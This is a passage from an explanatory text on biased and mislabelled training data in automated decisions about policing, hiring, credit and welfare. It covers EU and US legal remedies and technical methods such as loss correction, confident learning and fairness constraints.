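The rate of wrongful arrests is the software's false match rate multiplied by the share of false matches that officers accept. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, and 40 return a false match. If officers' checks clear 95 percent of the people matched, police arrest two innocent people. If the checks clear only half, police arrest 20 with the same software. Software that returned 4 false matches instead of 40 would bring the number back to two, even if the checks still cleared only half, as long as officers did not check less carefully because the software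 made fewer errors.

Some checks are also weaker than they look. Police may show a witness a set of photographs that includes the person the software found. But the software chose that person for resembling the culprit, so an honest witness is likely to pick the same face, even if that person is innocent. The case file will then list two pieces of evidence, although both rest on the same resemblance. A phone record or a train ticket is a better check because it does not depend on what anyone looks like.

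In November 2026, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales reported on police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored images. Bot Mutiny quotes the inspectors as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases this led to what the inspectors called inappropriate investigative action. The inspectors also found officers searching with blurred images or images that contained several faces, and forces keeping custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves more people open to a false match.

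Police seem to have made the same mistake in both bodies of evidence, but neither the inspectorate's findings nor the search figures show how often it leads to the arrest of an innocent person. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. Assuming the software finds 99 percent of the people who are in the database, nearly every search with a result included the right face if about three quarters of the people police searched for were in it. If only 40 percent were, 46 percent of the searches with a result returned only wrong faces.

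Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a much shorter watchlist, has a better record. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Officers can discover a mistake on the spot by speaking to the person, but only after stopping them.

It is still unsettled who is responsible. The inspectors found no comprehensive law on the technology, which makes it harder for police forces to know what safeguards they owe the public. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that police do not always log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. Ben Russell, speaking for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that forces remain committed to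 using the technology responsibly.

### One model, many employers

Suppose a good applicant has a 20 percent chance of being wrongly rejected by any one hiring model. If five employers use models whose errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If all five use the same model on the same information, the chance is 20 percent. The shared model is as accurate as the separate ones, but all five employers wrongly reject the same applicants.

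*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this happens, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its own database.

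The label therefore records whether someone already works for the employer, a proxy for being good at the job that can carry over any prejudice in past hiring. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and its overall results looked acceptable. The models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators usually look into a selection process when that ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

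But regulators apply that test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found ratios below 0.8 in a minority of positions, which attracted a disproportionate share of the applications:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
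| Extra applications the models would have recommended at the most favoured group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures come only from people who stated their race, about 40 percent of applicants. The researchers had no information on how well anyone would have done the job.

The researchers then looked at people who applied several times. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, and if every position had rejected people independently at that rate, the shares would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. People who apply ten times may choose more selective jobs, but the researchers' baseline allows for this, and rejection from every position was still more common than it predicted.

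Part of the excess would exist without a shared vendor, because real applicants differ in strength. Suppose half of them are strong, with a 20 percent chance of rejection at each employer, and half are weak, with a 60 percent chance. Four employers deciding independently would all reject the same 6.6 percent of applicants, compared with 2.6 percent if every applicant had the average 40 percent chance. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US firms, in which rejection everywhere was about as common as chance predicts. This comparison is limited because the experiment's designers made the résumés equally appealing, which left few weak applicants for every firm to turn down.

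Other details point more directly to the shared system. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the others. Pymetrics also stored each person's game results for 330 days, so a poor result could count against an applicant for most of a year. In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But if people applied only to jobs like those they had actually sought, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

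Varied models would not create more jobs. If 100 people compete for 60 posts, 40 go without under any system, and variety may only change which 40. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines who ends up with a job instead of who passes the first screening. It also discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people excluded by a shared algorithm can reasonably reject the arrangement if an affordable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just shift it to other people. One reply is that shifting exclusion has some value when it results from an error. Forty people who miss out this month and succeed the next are better off than 40 who miss out every time because a model misclassifies them in the same way.

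Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges in a lawsuit filed in 2023 that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

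In 2024, a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent and can therefore be held liable under discrimination law. In 2025, the court provisionally allowed his age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. These rulings decided who may sue whom, not whether Workday's software discriminates or what data it learned from. The pymetrics results are not evidence on either question, because they come from a different company with a different method.

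### What people can demand in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

For years, people could be denied this right when one company calculated a score and another used it to make a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. When someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain, it answered that it had made no decision. The bank had made the decision but could not explain the score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The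 same reasoning could apply to other scores that an official or a manager nearly always follows.

A person in that position can demand:

- a copy of the personal data that the organisation holds about them, and the correction of any errors in it
- meaningful information about how the organisation reached the decision
- in most cases, a review by a human being, to whom they can put their side and contest the result.

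In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that the company that calculates a score must explain, in terms the person can follow, which of their data it used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

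These rights work better for some data errors than for others. At the lender whose officers had misjudged many creditworthy applicants from one poor neighbourhood, an applicant from there with a true chance of 0.70 gets a score of 0.42. All the data about her are accurate, so she has nothing to correct. From a good explanation, she would learn that her score would have been 0.70 with a different postcode, which would help if she wanted to complain. She would not learn that the difference comes from mistakes about other people, whose files she has no right to see.

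A human reviewer may not know this either. A reviewer who only confirms that the score follows from the inputs will find nothing wrong, and one who receives no explanation, like the Dutch officials, has little information besides the score. The regulation also does not cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate and generally weaker EU law.

### Disparate impact in the United States

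US federal law has no general right of this kind. A lender must give a refused borrower its main reasons, but most employers owe rejected applicants no explanation. Applicants can rely on the doctrine of disparate impact, which applies to practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended it. Under Title VII, the main law on employment discrimination, applicants must first show that a particular practice has such an effect. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

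The doctrine suits cases of flawed training data because designers who choose a poor proxy label rarely intend harm. It also makes the unit of counting very important. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools seems to let a vendor merge data from many jobs and employers, which would have hidden everything in the table above. They also stress that failing the four-fifths test does not by itself make a practice illegal, and that they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available.

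In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes. But a president cannot repeal a statute, so the doctrine remains in Title VII and private plaintiffs can still use it.

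Rejected applicants now have to build disparate-impact cases themselves. Such a case requires figures on thousands of people, but an applicant sees only their own rejection. A federal agency could demand the figures from an employer, while an individual usually gets them only after persuading a court to let a lawsuit proceed. Mobley's age claim faces another obstacle, because two federal appeals courts outside California have held that age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. People whom a model wrongly flags for a welfare check or a police search are in a worse position still, because they cannot use Title VII, which covers only employment.

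### Whether people would do better

Loan officers, caseworkers and witnesses misjudge people too, and many of them cannot explain their judgments any better than a model's owner can explain the model's. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were biased. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the US convictions that DNA tests later overturned. Anyone who wants to withdraw a model has to consider who will make the decisions afterwards.

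Fair comparisons between models and recruiters are hard to find. The experiment with invented résumés found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions, and 10.6 percent of pymetrics positions failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants. The higher figure doesn't show that the models were more prejudiced than the recruiters, because the two figures measure different things. The researchers controlled how the résumés differed, so the 7 percent measures the effect of the name. The 10.6 percent reflects every difference in how the groups played the games, whether or not it was relevant to the job. Studies of recruiters who work with algorithms also disagree. Bommasani and colleagues cite some in which following the recommendations led to better or less conventional hires, and one in which human judgments were more discriminatory with such recommendations than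 without them.

The argument from human error is strongest where a model replaces many people who share a prejudice, and weakest where their prejudices differ, because a person one manager dislikes can apply to another. It also leaves out how officials treat the result. A detective who hears that a stranger looks a bit like the suspect will probably ask where the stranger was that night, but Dillon's account of where he was did not help him once the software had produced a match.

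Models have one clear advantage over recruiters, because researchers can test them on a scale that no recruiter would tolerate. The pymetrics simulation produced more than 460,000 decisions about the same 939 people, but it was possible only because the company agreed to it. In Denmark, the agency did not share its code and overwrote its records, so claimants have the drawbacks of a model without the benefit of such testing.

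## What can be repaired, and with what information

Most of the faults described so far have a known remedy, but each remedy needs information that the flawed records do not contain. A lender can correct for its officers' mistakes if it knows how often they made them, and a welfare office can learn about the cases it ignored if it checks some of them. Without such information, developers have to guess what went wrong, and a repair based on a wrong guess can make the classifier worse.

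### The error rates

Suppose annotators mislabel positives with probability a and negatives with probability b. Natarajan and colleagues found a way to change the loss so that training on these labels gives, on average, the same result as training on correct ones. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates their formula. If L₁ is the ordinary loss for a case labelled 1 and L₀ is the ordinary loss for a case labelled 0, the corrected losses are

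Label 1: [(1 − b) × L₁ − a × L₀]/(1 − a − b)

Label 0: [(1 − a) × L₀ − b × L₁]/(1 − a − b)

Each formula subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, to make up for the cases in which the annotator chose wrongly.

In the benefit example with 60 wrong labels, a is 0 and b is 1/3 for applicants with fluctuating incomes. The 180 applications with a recorded error keep their ordinary loss, (1 − s)². The other 120 now have a loss of 1.5 × s² − 0.5 × (1 − s)². The total is

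180 × (1 − s)² + 120 × [1.5 × s² − 0.5 × (1 − s)²] = 120 × (1 − s)² + 180 × s²

This equals the loss that correct labels would have produced, and it is smallest at s = 0.4. The office no longer flags these 300 applicants, although it still does not know which 60 labels are wrong. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) gets the same result by weighting the applications. Each recorded error counts as two thirds of an application and each of the others as one and a half, so the weighted counts are 120 and 180 instead of 180 and 120.

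The correction depends on b, the rate at which caseworkers wrongly accuse applicants whose forms are sound. For fluctuating incomes, the corrected score is (0.6 − b)/(1 − b). If the office estimates b at less than 0.2, this score stays above 1/2 and the office still flags everyone in the group. Using one average rate for all applicants also fails. Caseworkers wrongly accused 60 of the 810 applicants with sound forms, or 7.4 percent. Applying that rate to both groups lowers the score for fluctuating incomes only to 0.57, and lowers the score for steady incomes from 0.10, which was correct, to 0.03. Correcting systematic errors therefore requires a separate rate for each group.

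Most methods of this kind need the error rates, according to *Peer Loss Functions*, and researchers have either assumed them or estimated them from correct labels, repeated labels or further assumptions. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* estimates b as the lowest score any case receives. A case with no chance of being positive gets a positive label only by mistake, so its score is b. The method works only if the data contain such cases. Here all 300 applicants have a score of 0.6, so the method would estimate b as 0.6, which would imply that none of them had made an error.

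The office could instead recheck a random 60 of the 300 forms. It would find about 36 sound ones, 12 of them wrongly recorded as having an error, and estimate b at 0.33. With so few forms, the true value could plausibly be between 0.18 and 0.49, and at the lower end the office would still flag everyone. In this simple case, the office could also estimate the true share of errors directly from the 60 forms. The correction is more useful when there are many features, because a small sample is enough to estimate two error rates but cannot cover every combination of features.

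Random errors that are equally common in both classes are easier to handle. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which applied corrected losses to neural networks, notes that some loss functions then give the right rule even when the error rate is unknown. It also warns that if a classifier is limited to very simple rules, typically linear ones, even mild errors of this kind can reduce it to near guessing. Adriaensen and colleagues allow for more complicated faults. Designers describe how they think the bias arose as a network of probabilities and train the model to predict the unbiased label behind the recorded one, so the result can be only as good as their description.

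### A second opinion on individual labels

A corrected loss leaves the wrong entries in people's files. To find those entries, Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning in their study of ten benchmarks:

1. Divide the data into parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no example influences its own score.
2. For each category, average the scores it receives among the examples labelled with it. This average is the category's threshold.
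3. If an example's score for some other category reaches that category's threshold, treat its label as a likely error.
4. Ask people to check these labels.

Crowdworkers confirmed about half of the errors that the method suggested. The method also estimates how often annotators mistake each category for each of the others, and a corrected loss can use these rates.

The method works only if the model's mistakes differ from the annotators', and the benefit example shows how badly it can fail otherwise. Trained on the caseworkers' labels, the model gives applicants with fluctuating incomes a score of 0.6 and those with steady incomes 0.1. The thresholds come out at 0.46 for "serious error" and 0.82 for "sound". The method then flags the labels of the 120 applicants with fluctuating incomes whom caseworkers had recorded as sound, and the 70 with steady incomes whom they had recorded as making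 errors. All 190 of these labels are correct. The method flags none of the 60 wrong labels, because the model has learned to predict errors for the same people as the caseworkers did.

A model with more features would do better if something in the forms distinguished the wrongly accused from the rest. But a toxicity classifier that has learned from its annotators to treat a dialect as offensive will tend to reproduce their labels. Finding such errors requires another source of information, such as annotators who know the dialect. Proxy labels, such as the bills behind the care-management score, may contain no wrong entries.

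### The true share of each group

Suppose 100 people from a small town applied for loans and 40 of them were creditworthy, but the lender has lost the files of half of those 40. Its records now contain 20 creditworthy applicants and 60 others, so a model trained on them will underestimate how likely the town's applicants are to be creditworthy. Counting each of the 20 twice restores the original ratio of 40 to 60.

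The lender has to know that the true share was 40 percent to choose that weight. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers a lender who does not know it and increases the weight of the disadvantaged group's positives until their share matches the other group's. If half of the applicants elsewhere were creditworthy, each of the 20 would count three times. An applicant from the town with a true chance of 0.4 would then get a score of 0.5, and the lender would start approving people who will probably default. Amsterdam took a similar risk with Smart Check when it equalised the recorded shares for two groups of nationalities.

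Weighting is less exact when the files exist but have the wrong labels. Suppose half of the applicants from a neighbourhood are creditworthy, but loan officers labelled 40 percent of those as not creditworthy. Increasing the weight of the remaining positives until they make up half of the total puts the threshold of 1/2 in the right place. But an applicant with a true 0.9 chance of being creditworthy scores only 0.73, so a lender that requires 0.8 would wrongly refuse them.

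### Which group each example belongs to

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can leave the loss on a small group high. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the Waterbirds dataset, minimised the loss of the worst group instead. After each batch of examples, their method multiplies a group's weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Groups on which the network keeps doing badly therefore count more and more in training.

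This barely helped at first on two of the three datasets, because the networks had memorised their training examples and no group had much loss left to reduce. It helped a great deal once the researchers stopped training early. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group rose from 60.0 to 86.0 percent on Waterbirds, from 41.1 to 88.3 percent for hair colour, and from 65.7 to 77.7 percent for sentence pairs, while average accuracy fell by about one to four points.

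Training that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss requires knowing the group of every training example, whereas retraining only the last layer requires this for a much smaller set. Both methods also rely on correct labels. If annotators have mislabelled many people in one group, that group may have the highest loss, and the first method will then give the most weight to reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

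### Outcomes for people nobody suspected

None of these methods can supply the outcome of an investigation that never took place. In the benefit example with correct labels, suppose the office checks a random one in ten of the 700 applicants with steady incomes, instead of recording them all as sound. It will find about seven errors in 70 checks. If each checked application counts as ten in training, the score for steady incomes will be about 0.1 instead of 0, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

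The office can check some groups of applications at a higher rate than others, as long as every application has some chance of being checked and the office records that chance. It might check one in five of the applications just below its threshold and one in twenty of the rest, then weight the checked applications by five and twenty respectively.

These checks burdened 63 people, out of 70, who had done nothing wrong. Comparing groups requires many more checks. If the true rates of error were 7 percent in one group and 10 percent in another, the office would need about 1,350 random checks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Amsterdam's whole pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications. In some settings, random checks are unacceptable. Courts will not release murder suspects at random to see what they do, and random police searches would infringe the rights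 of the people searched. Random checks also depend on what the investigator records, so an investigator who judges one group more severely will still produce biased labels.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the right rule

Designers who have none of this information sometimes impose a fairness constraint, which limits training to rules that treat groups equally by some measure. Blum and Stangl proved that such a constraint can increase accuracy when the data are biased against one group, although many people expect it to reduce accuracy.

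They assume that the best possible rule approves the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly, so the groups have equal base rates. Some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples then disappear from the data or receive a negative label at random. The equal opportunity constraint requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, calculated from the biased records.

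For example, suppose a lender has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. In each group, half the applicants look strong, and 80 percent of those would repay, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Loan officers labelled group A correctly but recorded a random half of group B's creditworthy applicants as not creditworthy. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Errors according to the records | Real errors | Recorded true positive rate, A | Recorded true positive rate, B |
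|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants from both groups | 230 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Approve strong applicants from A and nobody from B | 210 | 260 | 80% | 0% |
| Approve nobody | 450 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary training produces a rule that rejects everyone in group B, because only 40 percent of that group's strong applicants have a positive label. The equal opportunity constraint rules this out unless the lender also rejects everyone in group A, which would produce far more errors. The best rule that satisfies the constraint approves strong applicants from both groups. It is less accurate than the ordinary rule when measured against the recorded labels (77 percent instead of 79), but its true accuracy is higher (80 percent instead of 74).

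The proof needs group A to be large enough and the labels not too noisy. In this example, the constraint would fail if group B were more than three times as large as group A, since rejecting everyone would then look better. Equalised odds, another common constraint, would exclude the best rule because it also requires equal false positive rates. According to the records, approving strong applicants gives a false positive rate of 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B.

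*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any data distribution, provided that the amount of bias meets certain conditions and the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust.

### When the same constraint fails

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports simulations that seem to contradict this. One used 100,000 artificial loan applicants, half of them in a disadvantaged group. Belonging to that group had no effect on applicants' true creditworthiness but lowered their recorded creditworthiness. Baumann and his coauthors trained a model on the records, set separate thresholds for each group to satisfy various constraints, and compared the decisions with the true labels. Equalising true positive rates failed, as did every other constraint calculated from the recorded label. A developer who checked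 the results against the records would have wrongly concluded that the model was fair.

Equalising the share of each group that gets a loan did work. But the researchers attribute this to the bias they had built, which lowered the hidden score of everyone in the disadvantaged group by the same amount. This left the order of people within the group unchanged, so taking the same share from each group selected the right people. In another simulation, the bias marked down group members with low incomes and marked up those with high incomes. Equal selection rates then equalised the number of loans but had little effect on the other gaps. Leaving group membership out of the features worked in both simulations because no other feature revealed it. In real data, other features usually do.

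The proof and the simulations are compatible because they assume different kinds of labeling error. In Blum and Stangl's model, officers mislabel creditworthy people at random, so those who keep a positive label are typical of all creditworthy people, and the true positive rate calculated from the records matches the real one. A uniform reduction in scores instead removes the positive label from creditworthy people near the borderline, so those who keep it are the strongest.

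Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy people, 50 of them clear cases and 50 borderline ones. In group A, the lender approves all the clear cases and 30 borderline ones, a true positive rate of 80 percent. In group B, the officers recorded only the 50 clear cases as creditworthy. The lender can satisfy equal opportunity on these records by approving 40 of those 50 and none of the borderline cases, which gives loans to 40 percent of group B's creditworthy people.

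This second kind of mistake is probably more common, since a prejudiced officer is more likely to refuse a borderline applicant than an outstanding one. Both studies also assume that the groups are really equal. If fewer people in one group would repay, for example because they have lower incomes, the records can look much the same as if officers had misjudged them. But Baumann finds that equal selection rates reduce accuracy in that case. A developer needs to know how the bias arose to choose the right constraint, and finding that out requires a sample of cases relabelled by a better method.

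### Whether to build the system at all

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts explains that these methods can show that a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, but not whether the difference is justified or who belongs in the comparison. Requiring the algorithm to select equal numbers of men and women has a similar weakness, because there are "a billion ways" to do so. An employer could choose the men carefully and the women at random, which would defeat the purpose.

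Amnesty International argues that the Dutch government has handled fraud detection so badly that it may be better to stop using algorithms for it. Weerts only partly agrees, and thinks such a system could work in some cases if its builders did everything properly. But that requires lawyers, data scientists, experts in the field, and money to keep the system running. Weerts suggests that governments might do better to spend these resources on preventing fraud.

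Without a new model, a city still relies on its existing procedure, which may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. But the city can improve that procedure without a model by writing clearer forms, checking some randomly chosen cases, and using the results to find out whom its caseworkers misjudge. Designers should therefore compare a model with the best procedure that the same money could buy. The case against building a model is strongest where nobody can measure the target concept even for a small sample, because nobody could then tell whether a repair had worked.

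### What EU law asks of training data

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and welfare. Several of its requirements match faults described in earlier sections. Developers must:

- document where the data came from, and why someone originally collected any personal data
- have suitable procedures for labelling and cleaning
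- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps against them
- take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The duty to state assumptions may be its most useful requirement, since a developer who had to write "we assume that cost measures need for care" might have questioned that assumption. But Article 10 does not require developers to recheck a sample of labels or investigate randomly chosen cases, so a developer could look for bias using only records in which it doesn't show.

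Article 10 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

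One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Developers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law, but most of the standards are still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management.

The same amendment added Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a provision in Article 10 that covered only the developers of high-risk systems, and extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This could give developers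 the group labels that worst-group training needs, and let a welfare agency calculate its error rates for migrants. But the European Union states that, for everyone except the developers of high-risk systems, the permission creates no duty to look for bias.
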